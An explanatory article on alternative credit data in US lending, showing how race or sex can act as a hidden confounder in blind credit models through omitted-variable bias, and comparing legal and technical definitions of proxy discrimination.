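# Alternative credit data and hidden confounding by protected attributes

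## Alternative data and how lenders use it

Alternative credit data is information that lenders use to judge a borrower but that does not appear in the traditional credit file, such as bank transactions, rent payments, education, shopping habits and the type of phone an applicant owns. Lenders have turned to such data partly because millions of people have no usable credit file. Some of these data points differ on average between racial groups, or between men and women, and default rates can differ too. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so lenders normally leave both out of their models. Race or sex can then be a hidden confounder, which is a common cause missing from the model. Some of the predictive power that the model assigns to an applicant's college or phone may come from group membership instead.

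### From past loans to a decision

Developers train a credit model on loans whose outcomes are known. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the American research group FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) used records of 424,546 people who opened a credit account in 2018 or early 2019. For each person, they had the credit file and bank history up to the month before the account opened, and the first twelve months of repayment. They counted a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or if the lender wrote off the debt, repossessed the collateral or began foreclosure. Just over 2% of the borrowers defaulted.

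The model is a formula fitted to those records. In logistic regression, the most common traditional method, it has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where the x's are facts about the applicant (the share of a card limit in use, say, or the number of late payments) and p is the predicted probability of default. Fitting means choosing the weights b that bring the predictions as close as possible to the defaults that actually happened. Machine-learning methods allow more complicated formulas. XGBoost, the one Zhao and Cochran used, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left.

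When a new application arrives, the lender enters the applicant's details into the model and compares the predicted risk, p, with a cut-off. Zhao and Cochran consider a cut-off of 3% likely for a cautious mainstream lender. At that level, an applicant with a predicted risk of 2% gets the loan and one with a risk of 5% does not. Many lenders also use p to set the interest rate.

This procedure has a gap, because people whom every lender refused leave no repayment record to learn from. Some lenders try to narrow it. Upstart, an American online lending platform, wrote in its *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 that it had begun training its model on loans that its past applicants took out elsewhere. That helps with applicants whom one lender refused and another accepted, but not those whom every lender refused.

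Modelers commonly judge how well a model ranks borrowers by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Zhao and Cochran's logistic model built on credit files alone reached 0.865. Calibration is a separate measure of how closely predicted default rates match actual ones. If a well-calibrated model assigns 1,000 borrowers a 3% risk each, about 30 of them should default.

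A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Zhao and Cochran, following a common practice, weighted their training data to have only three good loans for each bad one. A model fitted to such data may rank borrowers very well, but its raw default probabilities will be far too high unless someone rescales them. A model can also be well calibrated overall but not within groups. Suppose the 1,000 borrowers with a predicted default risk of 3% consist of two groups of 500, and 10 people default in one group and 20 in the other. The model predicted the total correctly but overstated the first group's risk and understated the second's.

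### The traditional file and the people outside it

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep the nationwide credit files in the United States. According to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), a file records the number and age of a person's credit accounts, how much of their credit they use, their repayment history, and any collections, write-offs, repossessions, foreclosures and bankruptcies. Scoring companies turn this information into a number. The most widely used score, FICO, ranges from 300 to 850 and gives about 35% of its weight to payment history, 30% to amounts owed, 15% to the length of the history, and 10% each to new credit and the mix of credit types.

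Credit files leave out much of a household's financial history. Lux and Zoltak (2024) point out in *Alternate Data in Credit Underwriting* that companies report to the credit bureaus voluntarily, and that landlords and utilities have little incentive to do so. Someone can therefore pay rent on time for twenty years and still have no credit history.

*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025), published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives the best current count of such people. In December 2020, about 7.0 million American adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record. Another 9.8% had a record but no score, because the record was stale (5.9%) or held too little information (3.9%). Together that is about 32 million people, or one adult in eight. The Federal Reserve was still using these figures in October 2025. Many articles say that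 26 million adults have no record, a figure from a 2015 CFPB report whose sample accidentally left out records containing only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. The correction cut the estimated share of adults with no record in 2010 from 11.0% to 5.8%.

Estimates of the "thin file" population are harder to compare because sources define the term differently. The Federal Reserve applies it to the 25 million adults who have a credit record but no score. Zhao and Cochran apply it to anyone with two or fewer credit accounts, with or without a score, and cite an Equifax estimate of 62 million for 2022. Lux and Zoltak give the same figure for people with fewer than five accounts, but the two definitions are unlikely to both fit that number. By the two-account definition, about 69 million adults have a thin file or no file. People with thin files who do have a score may still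 face extra requirements or higher prices.

Black and Hispanic adults are more likely to lack a credit score. Cochran, in *The Next Frontier*, reports that certain scoring models could not score nearly 30% of Black and Hispanic consumers, compared with about 16% of white and Asian consumers. These figures predate the CFPB's correction, and Kambara gives no breakdown by race, so the current size of the gap is uncertain. Scores also differ by race among people who have them. Lux and Zoltak put one in five Black consumers below 620, the threshold for "subprime", compared with one in nine Hispanic and one in nineteen white consumers. Traditional data are therefore not a neutral baseline for judging alternative data.

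### Kinds of alternative data

Cash flow, the record of money entering and leaving a bank account, is the alternative data most closely related to repayment. Lenders can use summaries, such as the average balance or the number of overdrafts, or examine individual transactions. Several of these measures have counterparts in the traditional credit score. The Federal Reserve pairs overdraft history with payment history, and the age of the bank account with the length of the credit history. Zhao and Cochran derived 1,976 variables from bank records, though their final logistic models typically needed only 10 to 20.

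Lenders now use cash-flow data. Zhao and Cochran report that adoption has accelerated mainly among large banks and fintech firms (companies that offer financial services through software). How far it has spread beyond them is less clear. In Mastercard's *Expanding access to credit through smarter insights*, 76% of lenders say their use of alternative data has grown over five years, but Mastercard sells alternative data services. A survey of American bankers by S&P Global (2026) found that open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other firms, remained a lower priority than AI and instant payments. Both findings can be true if use is growing from a low base.

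Rent, phone and utility payments resemble loan payments because they show whether a person meets a regular obligation. Lenders use these records, but unevenly. Lux and Zoltak note that Equifax has access to an industry database of telecom and utility payments that its two rivals lack. *BNPL, Rent and Trended Data are Reshaping How Borrowers are Judged* (Raynaud, 2026) describes mortgage underwriting that now includes rent history and "buy now, pay later" purchases, which shoppers pay off in installments.

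Education and employment are better evidence of future income than of past financial conduct. Upstart, a sizable lending platform, uses both. Its help page for applicants, *Minimum credit requirements for loan approval*, says the factors it considers include the highest level of education, the field of study, the school attended and employment history. By June 2026, according to Upstart's *Fair lending* page, the company had served more than 4 million customers and facilitated more than $61 billion in loans. The practice dates back to at least 2017, when, according to Upstart's (2020) application to the CFPB, the agency issued a letter saying that its staff had no present intention of acting against the company's model under the main federal law on credit discrimination.

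The Federal Reserve includes location in its table of alternative data but names no lender that bases credit decisions on it. In *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, Kesari and Verstraete (2025) treat zip codes as an example of information that society has already judged unfair to use in credit decisions. They also discuss the IP address, which identifies an internet connection, as a possible predictor with little obvious link to repayment.

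Lenders' past use of shopping, device and browsing data is better documented than their current use. Kesari and Verstraete write that fintech firms make credit decisions using what people buy, how quickly they scroll through a web page and how many friends they have on social media. However, they cite a 2016 article about the company ZestFinance for scrolling and a 2017 news report for friends. Hiller and Jones (2022), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, add the time of day a person applies. The Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group, says that Square, Chime, Venmo and SoFi are turning to models that use data such as spending patterns and online activity, but it does not distinguish between the companies' practices.

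The most concrete example is an old federal complaint against the card company CompuCredit, described in *Keeping Fintech Fair* (Evans, 2017). CompuCredit allegedly failed to tell customers that it might cut their credit limits if they used their cards for things like marriage counseling, therapy or tire repair. Shopping data has thus affected real borrowers and probably still does, if only through bank transactions, but outsiders can seldom tell which lenders use which data.

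The types of alternative data furthest from bank account records are the wording of loan applications and the results of psychometric tests, which are questionnaires meant to measure traits such as conscientiousness. Researchers have studied both as predictors of default. Neither appears in the Federal Reserve's table, and it is safer to regard them as research subjects than as established practice in American lending.

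### Wider access and the fear of redlining

The argument for alternative data is that it lets lenders find good borrowers whom traditional credit files miss. Some of these borrowers have no credit score. Others, whom researchers call "invisible primes", have low scores and short credit histories but are unlikely to default. Automation matters as much as the data. The Federal Reserve calculates that a $500 loan repaid in three installments at 36% a year brings in about $30, too little to pay someone to read bank statements. A computer can read them cheaply. Without such a loan, the borrower may turn to a payday loan at nearly 400% a year.

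The size of the gains depends heavily on the comparison. According to Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report*, the company's model approves 41% more applicants than a traditional model with seven inputs, at interest rates 33% lower. Upstart built both models and ran them on its own applicants. When Zhao and Cochran added bank data to a full set of credit-file variables, approvals at the 3% cut-off rose by only half a percentage point, in a sample that included few people with thin files. The Federal Reserve says that many alternative-data models have not yet been through a whole business cycle, so their performance in a recession is unknown.

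The main worry about alternative data is a return of redlining, the practice of refusing loans, or offering worse ones, to people in certain neighborhoods because of the residents' race or national origin. The term refers to American maps of the 1930s that colored supposedly risky districts red, including many Black neighborhoods. A lender with enough data can discriminate in the same way without a map. Evans, then a fair-lending lawyer at the Federal Reserve, mentions reports that some lenders checked whether an applicant's online social network included people with poor credit. Where people's friends tend to be their neighbors, an applicant from a poor district would be penalized for the neighbors' credit records.

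American law forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of protected attributes, which include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. A bank may not, for example, refuse someone a credit card for being unmarried. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected attribute, openly or through a stand-in for it. Loan officers who charge minority borrowers more than equally qualified white borrowers commit it, whether or not they intend to discriminate. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more and either lacks sufficient business justification or is used despite a less harmful alternative. In a 2015 case that Evans describes, federal agencies alleged that a wholesale lender's policies on pricing and broker fees made minority borrowers pay more and served no legitimate business need. The Trump administration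 has said that it intends to end liability for disparate impact.

Evans proposes asking first what "nexus with creditworthiness" any new kind of data has, where creditworthiness means a borrower's ability and willingness to repay. Lael Brainard, a Federal Reserve governor, had used the same phrase about social media data the year before, as Finextra's *Fed Governor sounds warning on alternative credit scoring data* (2016) reported. Evans's rule of thumb is that the more speculative the link, the higher the risk of breaking fair-lending law. Bank records pass this test easily, but the school an applicant attended and anything that closely reflects past segregation need careful analysis.

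Kesari and Verstraete think an intuitive link between a variable and creditworthiness is a poor guide to whether lenders should use it. Regulators and industry experts have variously asked for a "sufficient", "substantial", "logical", "close" or "significant" nexus, and it is unclear whether these are different standards. It is also too easy to invent a plausible explanation after finding a correlation. If a model found that people who drink coffee at breakfast repay more reliably, someone would explain that they are more alert and remember their bills. Kesari and Verstraete would have regulators test predictive accuracy and use intuition to help frame what is fair. They are right that a plausible explanation proves little, but an accuracy test alone can't settle whether lenders should use a variable either. An applicant's college, for example, may predict default quite well partly because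 of the race of the students who went there.

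## How a protected attribute becomes a hidden confounder

Repayment records do not show how much of the link between a borrower's college and default comes from the education and how much from the race of the college's students. To separate the two, researchers start with a diagram of what causes what.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows, with each arrow running from a cause to something it affects. An arrow from income to late payments means that a change in a borrower's income would change how often the borrower pays late. A missing arrow is also an assumption, because it means that one variable has no effect on the other, except perhaps through other variables in the graph.

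Two variables can move together even though neither affects the other. For example, people who carry lighters develop lung cancer more often because smoking leads people to carry lighters and also causes cancer. Smoking is a confounder, or common cause, and sits at a fork in a graph (lighter ← smoking → cancer). Comparing people with the same value of a confounder removes the false impression that one variable causes the other, so carrying a lighter would not predict cancer among smokers alone or non-smokers alone. A mediator lies between a cause and its effect, as tar in the lungs does in the chain smoking → tar → cancer, so comparing people with the same value of a mediator hides a real effect.

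*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) presents a causal graph for lending. A is the protected attribute, here race, W is creditworthiness, X is traditional data, D is the lender's decision and Y is default. The main chain is A → W → X → D. Race affects creditworthiness, for example through wealth and wages. Creditworthiness affects what is in the credit file, and the lender uses the file to decide. Creditworthiness also affects default (W → Y), and so does the decision (D → Y), since nobody can default on a loan they did not get. Lam assumes that A affects default only through W, so race would not help to predict default if a lender knew W exactly. But lenders don't know W exactly, because X measures it only in part.

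This framework is one of several proposals, and its author has a commercial interest in it. Lam is the founder and chief executive of Epistamai and holds a US patent on the method the paper recommends, *Bias Reduction in Machine Learning Model Training and Inference* (Lam, 2024). Scholars also dispute whether race can count as a cause.

### Three routes from the attribute to the decision

The direct route is A → D. Examples are a loan officer who turns down an applicant for being Black and a model that has race as an input and assigns Black applicants a higher risk. The legal term for this is disparate treatment.

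The indirect route is A → W → X → D. If employers discriminate against Black workers, those workers will earn less and may fall behind on their bills. The late payments appear in their credit files, so a lender who never learns their race will still refuse more of them. This can give rise to a disparate impact claim. The difference in ability to repay is real, but people disagree about whether it is fair to act on it. Lam traces much of the political argument to this point in a companion paper, *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). People who attribute group differences in W to outside circumstances regard the whole chain as biased, while those who attribute them to individual conduct do not.

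The spurious route needs another variable, Z, a piece of alternative data that race affects, such as an applicant's postcode. Because race (A) also affects creditworthiness (W), the graph contains the fork Z ← A → W. Postcode and creditworthiness would then be correlated even if where people live had no effect on their finances. A model trained on repayment records gives weight to postcode because of that correlation. When a lender uses the model, race affects the decision through postcode, and by more than postcode's own effect on repayment would justify.

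Other writers on fairness use the term "spurious effect" differently. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) divides the difference in outcomes between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The spurious part comes from variables that are correlated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. In data on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, for instance, race is associated with age, and age may influence predictions of reoffending. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) defines this part as the difference that would remain between two groups if an intervention gave all their members the same attribute. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that such effects lie causally before the attribute. In Lam's usage, which is the one that matters for alternative data, the attribute is the confounder and the spurious effect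 belongs to a data point such as a postcode.

### Postcodes and surnames

Lam divides alternative data into Z, which has some effect of its own on creditworthiness (W), and P, which has none. Postcode and education are examples of Z. Local employment affects whether residents can repay, and a degree can raise income, so there is a real path Z → W beside the spurious one. Lam's examples of P are a person's name, hair length and taste in music. In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Lam (2025) uses last names in particular. P predicts default only through the protected attribute (A), along the path P ← A → W. Lam would therefore keep P out of credit models but let lenders use Z after correcting for the spurious part.

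Sorting real data into these classes takes judgment. Even a name, which looks like the clearest case of P, may affect its owner's ability to repay. Lam's companion paper cites an experiment in which hiring managers treated otherwise identical résumés worse if the applicant's name sounded Black. If such treatment keeps people from getting jobs, there is an arrow from P to W. Definitions of a "proxy" for race also vary, and some cover Z as well as P.

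### A worked example

Suppose a lender has repayment records for 1,000 borrowers in group 1 and 1,000 in group 0. The lender also knows which of them regularly shop at a certain chain. This shopping signal is present in 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The lender has no other data and trains a blind model, one that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input.

In case P, the signal has no effect on default. The default rate is 15% in group 1 and 5% in group 0, with or without the signal. In case Z, the signal raises the default rate by 3 percentage points in each group.

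| Borrowers | Number | Defaults in case P | Defaults in case Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, signal | 600 | 90 (15%) | 96 (16%) |
| Group 1, no signal | 400 | 60 (15%) | 52 (13%) |
| Group 0, signal | 200 | 10 (5%) | 16 (8%) |
| Group 0, no signal | 800 | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |
| **All with signal** | 800 | 100 (12.5%) | 112 (14%) |
| **All without signal** | 1,200 | 100 (8.3%) | 92 (7.7%) |

The blind model can use only the last two rows. In case P it predicts a 12.5% risk for people with the signal and 8.3% for people without it, although the signal doesn't affect anyone's risk. The gap arises only because group 1 makes up three quarters of the people with the signal but a third of those without it. A lender with a cut-off of 10% would refuse 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 because of where they shop.

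In case Z, the model predicts 14% with the signal and 7.7% without it, a gap of 6.3 points. The signal's own effect accounts for 3 points, and the other 3.3 points are spurious.

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, so the usual check would not reveal its errors, which appear only within the groups. People in group 0 with the signal default at a rate of 8%, but the model predicts nearly twice that. People in group 1 without the signal default at a rate of 13%, but the model predicts 7.7%.

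### The omitted-variable formula

The spurious part follows a simple formula. Write the default rate, in percentage points, as

default rate = a + bZ + gA

where Z is 1 for borrowers with the signal and 0 for the rest, and A is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0. In case Z, a is 5, b is 3 and g is 8. The number b is the signal's own effect, and g is the residual group gap, the difference in default rates between groups that remains when the other inputs are equal.

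A blind model has to average over the groups. Let s₁ be group 1's share of the people with the signal, and s₀ its share of the people without it. Then

- rate with the signal = a + b + g × s₁
- rate without the signal = a + g × s₀
- difference = b + g × (s₁ − s₀)

The last term is the spurious part, the residual group gap times the difference in group share. Here s₁ is 0.75 and s₀ is 0.333, a difference of 0.417. In case Z the gap is 8 points, so the spurious part is 8 × 0.417 = 3.3 points. In case P the gap is 10 points, so the spurious part is 4.2 points, the whole difference between 12.5% and 8.3%.

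Statisticians know this as omitted-variable bias. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the version for a numerical variable, such as years of schooling:

spurious part = g × Cov(Z, A) / Var(Z)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much Z and A vary together, and the variance, Var, measures how much Z varies. For a yes-or-no signal, the fraction reduces to s₁ − s₀.

Žliobaitė applies the formula to invented salaries. Everyone earns 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, but immigrants earn 500 less because of prejudice. The immigrants in the data also tend to have less education. A regression that leaves out ethnicity estimates a base salary of 602 and adds 128 for each year of education. The extra 28 is part of the immigrant penalty, which the regression attributes to education. The model therefore penalizes anyone with little schooling, including natives.

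The formula keeps its form when the model has more inputs, but both factors then refer to people who are alike in those other inputs. One factor is the gap in default rates between groups with the same credit file, and the other is how well the signal still separates the groups among such people. If the signal affects the two groups differently, the split between real and spurious effects depends on which group's effect counts as the signal's own. In a logistic regression, the formula holds only approximately for the model's weights.

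Because the spurious part is a product, it is zero if the groups default at the same rate once the other inputs are equal, or if the signal is equally common in both groups. Žliobaitė notes that the bias would remain even with infinitely many observations, since a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong number.

The product also determines the sign of the bias, as the textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains for regressions in general. If group 1 has the higher residual default rate, a trait that is common in group 1 will look riskier than it is, and one that is rare in group 1, such as a degree from a certain college, will look safer than it is. Both errors disadvantage group 1 on average.

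The spurious part favors a disadvantaged group if its members default less than other people with the same data. Suppose the default rates in case Z were reversed, with 5% and 8% in group 1 and 13% and 16% in group 0. The spurious part would be −3.3 points, and the blind model would predict 10% with the signal and 10.3% without it. Shopping at the chain would seem to make a borrower slightly safer, although it really adds 3 points of risk. Group 1 would benefit because more of its members shop there.

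*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) cites findings that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk model without gender overstates women's risk. Such a model would give traits more common among women a spurious weight that lowers predicted risk, partly offsetting the overstatement. Loan records could show a similar gap if past lenders approved only exceptionally qualified minority applicants, who would then default less often than white borrowers. The economist Gary Becker proposed this difference in default rates as a test for discrimination.

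### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

Leaving race out of a model does not remove its influence on the predictions, because the confounding comes from borrowers' lives. People in group 1 are still more likely to have the signal and more likely to default, so the model still adds 3.3 points to the signal's weight. Leaving race out also makes this error harder to find. Lenders whose records include A can compare people with and without the signal inside each group and find the true difference of 3 points, but without A they can see only the total of 6.3.

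Economists described the problem well before the current interest in alternative data. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, discuss the "proxy effects" of variables that correlate with an omitted characteristic, such as zip codes and credit scores. The credit score example is a problem for Lam's view that traditional data does not act as a proxy because race affects it only through creditworthiness. Even if Lam's graph is right, the formula applies to credit scores too. A score measures W imperfectly, so in a blind model it picks up some of the group difference in W that it fails to measure. Lam can reasonably decline to call this spurious, since the score does reflect creditworthiness, but a blind model will still weight the score differently than a model that includes race.

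Žliobaitė argues that removing the attribute is "likely to amplify discrimination", but whether it does depends on the comparison. In case Z, the blind model's average prediction is 11.5% for group 1 and 8.9% for group 0, a gap of about 2.5 points. That is roughly double the 1.2-point gap that the signal's own effect would produce. However, the actual default rates are 14.8% and 5.6%, and a model that used group membership would reproduce that 9.2-point gap. Removing A is therefore worse for group 1 than counting only the signal's own effect, but much better than including A in the model.

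Experiments outside lending suggest that deleting a protected attribute often changes little. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) tested several models on the Adult data set, a standard set of census records for predicting high income. Removing gender left the models' accuracy and the disparities between men and women almost unchanged. The survey attributes this to the models reconstructing gender from other variables. That is plausible, but the result doesn't prove it, because disparities would also persist if men and women differed in things that themselves affect income, such as hours worked.

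*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) found more varied results across four policy problems. Leaving out the protected attribute reduced disparities somewhat in models for school crowdfunding and student outcomes. It had no effect in a model for housing safety and made disparities slightly worse on average in a model for inmates' mental health.

### Rebuilding the attribute from many inputs

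A single shopping signal is a weak predictor of someone's group, but a lender may have hundreds of signals. Suppose each signal is present in 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, and the signals are independent within each group. Guessing a person's group from one signal is right 55% of the time. Accuracy rises to about 69% when using the majority of 25 signals, about 84% with 100, and about 98% with 400. Real signals overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly.

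A model can come to rely on proxies for a protected attribute without anyone intending it. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors in predicting default. As long as the model leaves some difference between groups unexplained, any combination of inputs that tracks group membership will reduce those errors, so training tends to give it weight. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyzes how a linear model's prediction changes when the apparent gender of an application changes. The prediction moves by the sum, over all features, of each feature's change times its weight, so many small changes that push it in the same direction can matter more than one obvious proxy.

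Flexible models can also use patterns that no single variable reveals. Imagine two shops, each used by half of group 1 and half of group 0. Knowing whether a person uses one of the shops doesn't help predict their group. But suppose that everyone in group 1 uses both shops or neither, while everyone in group 0 uses exactly one. The two facts together then identify the group perfectly. A logistic regression with one weight per shop cannot use this pattern, but a decision tree can, by splitting on the first shop and then on the second. A reviewer who checked each input separately for correlation with race would find none.

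In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) expect bans on obvious proxies such as zip codes to achieve little. If the protected attribute still carries predictive information that the model lacks, a model trained without the best-known proxies will rely on less intuitive ones.

### Why better traditional data helps

Prince and Schwarcz add that the problem arises only where the protected trait contains predictive information that other data does not capture more directly. They imagine a life insurer whose model assigns higher premiums to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA gene variants. These variants greatly raise the risk of some cancers, and membership predicts claims because it is a sign of genetic risk. Membership would probably predict nothing in a model that already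 included applicants' genetic risk. Controlling for race instead would not reduce membership's predictive power, assuming that income and access to health care explain any racial differences in life expectancy.

In Lam's graph, race predicts default only because X measures creditworthiness incompletely. Two applicants with identical credit files may differ in savings or job security, and if those differences are related to race, default rates will differ by race even among applicants with identical files. Data that measures savings and job security directly will shrink this gap. Suppose bank records explained half of the 8-point gap in case Z, and the signal separated the groups as much as before. The spurious part would fall from 3.3 points to 4 × 0.417 = 1.7 points. If the records explained the whole gap, the spurious part would disappear.

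At that limit, though, the lender would have little use for the shopping signal. Z affects default only through W, so it could add nothing if X measured W perfectly. The gap in the traditional file that makes alternative data valuable also makes it prone to confounding, and both the value and the risk of confounding are likely to be largest for applicants with thin files.

A smaller residual gap is an improvement only if the new input narrows it by measuring something about the borrower's finances. Adding surnames to the model would also shrink the gap, because a surname carries information about race and the model would use it to predict the group difference in default. The size of the gap alone is therefore not enough to tell why it shrank.

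## What makes a variable a proxy, and how proxies are detected

Surnames and bank records can both narrow the residual group gap, but most people would call only the surname a proxy for race. Lawyers, regulators and computer scientists agree that lenders should not use proxies, but they define the term differently and so can disagree about whether a particular variable is one. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared the definitions by the relationships they require. Nearly all require a link between the variable and the protected attribute, and most also require the model to use the variable. Some add that the model's decisions must differ between groups, or that the model must use the variable because of its link with the attribute. Tschantz found no combination of these requirements that was clearly correct.

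### Correlation and reconstruction

The broadest definition of a proxy is any variable correlated with the protected attribute. Lenders can check this easily, and many do. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites interviews in which fair-lending practitioners described looking for such correlations and sorting variables into green, yellow and red lists. They also complained that regulators had given them no metrics for deciding which list a variable belongs on.

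Almost everything about a person correlates at least slightly with race, so this definition covers too much. Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test that predicts sickle-cell anemia. The result correlates with race because the gene variant is more common in some racial groups, but a doctor who relies on the test is not using it as a stand-in for race. The size of a correlation also depends on the population. It might be absent in the state of Georgia as a whole but strong in Atlanta, so a company that operates in both would have no single answer to whether the variable is a proxy.

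Correlation can also miss a variable that strongly indicates race for a small group of applicants. Suppose 12% of a lender's applicants are Black, and 2% of Black applicants but only 0.05% of the others attended a historically Black college. About 85% of the attendees would be Black. Yet the correlation between attending and being Black would be only 0.12, where 1 is perfect, because 98% of Black applicants did not attend one.

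*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts et al., 2024) handles this case better by defining proxy capacity as the extent to which someone could recreate the protected attribute from the variable. This can be tested by trying to predict race from the college, which would succeed here. The paper also distinguishes simple proxies, which are single variables, from complex proxies, which are sets of variables that together reveal the attribute.

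This definition still ignores what the lender uses the variable for. Someone who receives a monthly pension payment is probably over 60, but the payment is also direct evidence of a steady income. Complex proxies raise a larger difficulty, because a lender's combined inputs will often reveal race. Sharma points out that if creditworthiness differs between groups, such combinations of inputs may be essential for predicting it.

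### Predictive power that comes only through the attribute

Avery, Brevoort and Canner, economists at the Federal Reserve, used a narrower definition in a 2012 paper on credit scoring: a proxy is a variable that predicts default only because of its association with the protected attribute. In Lam's terms, this describes P but not Z. A variable that still predicts default among people of the same group is therefore not a proxy, which gives a way to test for one.

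Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives an extreme example from lending. A bank is not allowed to refuse loans because of marital status, so its model predicts default from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. Each variable accounts for half of the model's predictive power. When a statistician adds marital status, both lose their predictive power, because they had predicted default only by indicating divorce. Fagan would have lenders remove any proxy whose removal does not reduce accuracy, but is mostly agnostic about what to do when it does.

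Few real variables are that simple. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) describes a bank whose algorithm uses zip codes and, without anyone intending it, disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment if the model controlled for race. They are therefore not a proxy under the Federal Reserve economists' definition, although they are the best-known example of one. The shopping signal in case Z also falls outside the definition, because part of its effect does not come from the protected attribute.

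Hellman directs this objection at Prince and Schwarcz, whom she reads as requiring that all of a variable's predictive power come through the protected trait. But Tschantz quotes them as saying that the variable's usefulness must derive "at least in part" from its disparate impact. Zip codes and the signal in case Z could both meet that weaker condition. The objection is therefore stronger against the Federal Reserve economists' version.

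Sharma instead objects that a variable could be a proxy when a lender predicts one outcome but not when it predicts another. This is inconvenient for a company that wants one list of banned variables, but anyone concerned with hidden confounding has to accept it, because the size of the spurious effect depends on how much default rates differ between groups.

### Causal paths and the inside of the model

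*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines proxies with a causal graph. A proxy is a variable, such as a name or the language spoken at home, that the protected attribute influences and that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. There is potential proxy discrimination if a path runs from the attribute through the proxy to the model's prediction. The discrimination is actual if changing the proxy, and with it the variables it influences, would change the prediction.

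A model can fail this test without ever seeing the proxy. Suppose employers pay people with certain names $4,000 a year less, and a lender's model adds half a point of predicted risk for each $1,000 of missing income. A different name would then change the prediction by 2 points. To cancel that effect, the lender would have to tell the model the name and subtract 2 points. For a linear model, the rule is

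weight on proxy = −(weight on the other input × proxy's effect on that input)

Leaving the proxy out is enough only if it affects none of the model's inputs.

Whether a variable counts as a proxy depends largely on the analyst's judgment. Kilbertus and colleagues contrast proxies with "resolving" variables, through which the analyst accepts the attribute's influence as legitimate. Two analysts with the same causal graph could therefore classify postcode differently. Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that different causal graphs can produce identical data even though only one of them contains a path the analyst would object to, so data can't always settle such disputes.

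Tschantz also doubts that a proxy has to be an effect of the attribute. An employer who wanted to avoid workers with high medical costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both willingness and low medical costs, and neither causes the other. A surname is similar, because people get both their surname and their racial background from their parents.

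A definition by Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, needs no causal graph of society, but it does need access to the model's code. They look for an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. They illustrate it with a bank that serves two mostly white and two mostly Black zip codes:

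- If the bank refuses everyone from the two Black zip codes, it uses zip code as a proxy.
- If it refuses one white and one Black zip code, its grouping of zip codes is unrelated to race, so there is no proxy use.
- If it refuses keen applicants from the Black zip codes and lukewarm ones from the white zip codes, approval rates can be equal. The bank is still sorting people by race, in a way that hurts the Black applicants who most want a loan.

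Comparing approval rates would fail to flag the last bank. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson adapted the approach to linear regression in 2018. Their method searches for a part of the formula that is associated with the protected attribute and also affects the prediction. Each part is made by keeping some or all of each variable's weight.

Datta and colleagues' strict definition requires the variable and the protected attribute to predict each other. Attendance at a historically Black college fails this test because a person's race is a poor predictor of which college they attended. The definition can also be too broad. Tschantz imagines an algorithm that uses a gym member's locker room to predict which exit they will leave by. The locker room reveals their sex and influences the output, but sex has little to do with the prediction. Datta and colleagues expect such cases and leave it to human judgment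 whether a particular use is acceptable.

### Why correlation does not settle the matter

Hellman, a law professor, sorts accounts of proxies into statistical, historical and intentional ones. The intentional account comes from American constitutional law. Massachusetts once gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women. By that standard, a model that finds its own patterns would hardly ever count as using a proxy.

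The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a historical account of proxies. As Hellman describes it, a variable is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past discrimination against their group. The variable need not correlate with group membership today, and Johnson calls the focus on correlation a red herring. Her account explains why zip codes seem suspect, but it fits the Facebook group for people with a genetic risk of disease less well, because such people might seek each other's company even if nobody had ever discriminated against them.

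Hellman thinks all three accounts describe how people use the word "proxy." The important question is whether the law should treat the use of a variable as if it were the use of race or sex, and that depends on why the law protects those attributes. She argues that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, conveys much the same message as marking down women, so Wellesley is a proxy for sex. Zip codes are a less clear case, and their social meaning comes from the public memory of redlining.

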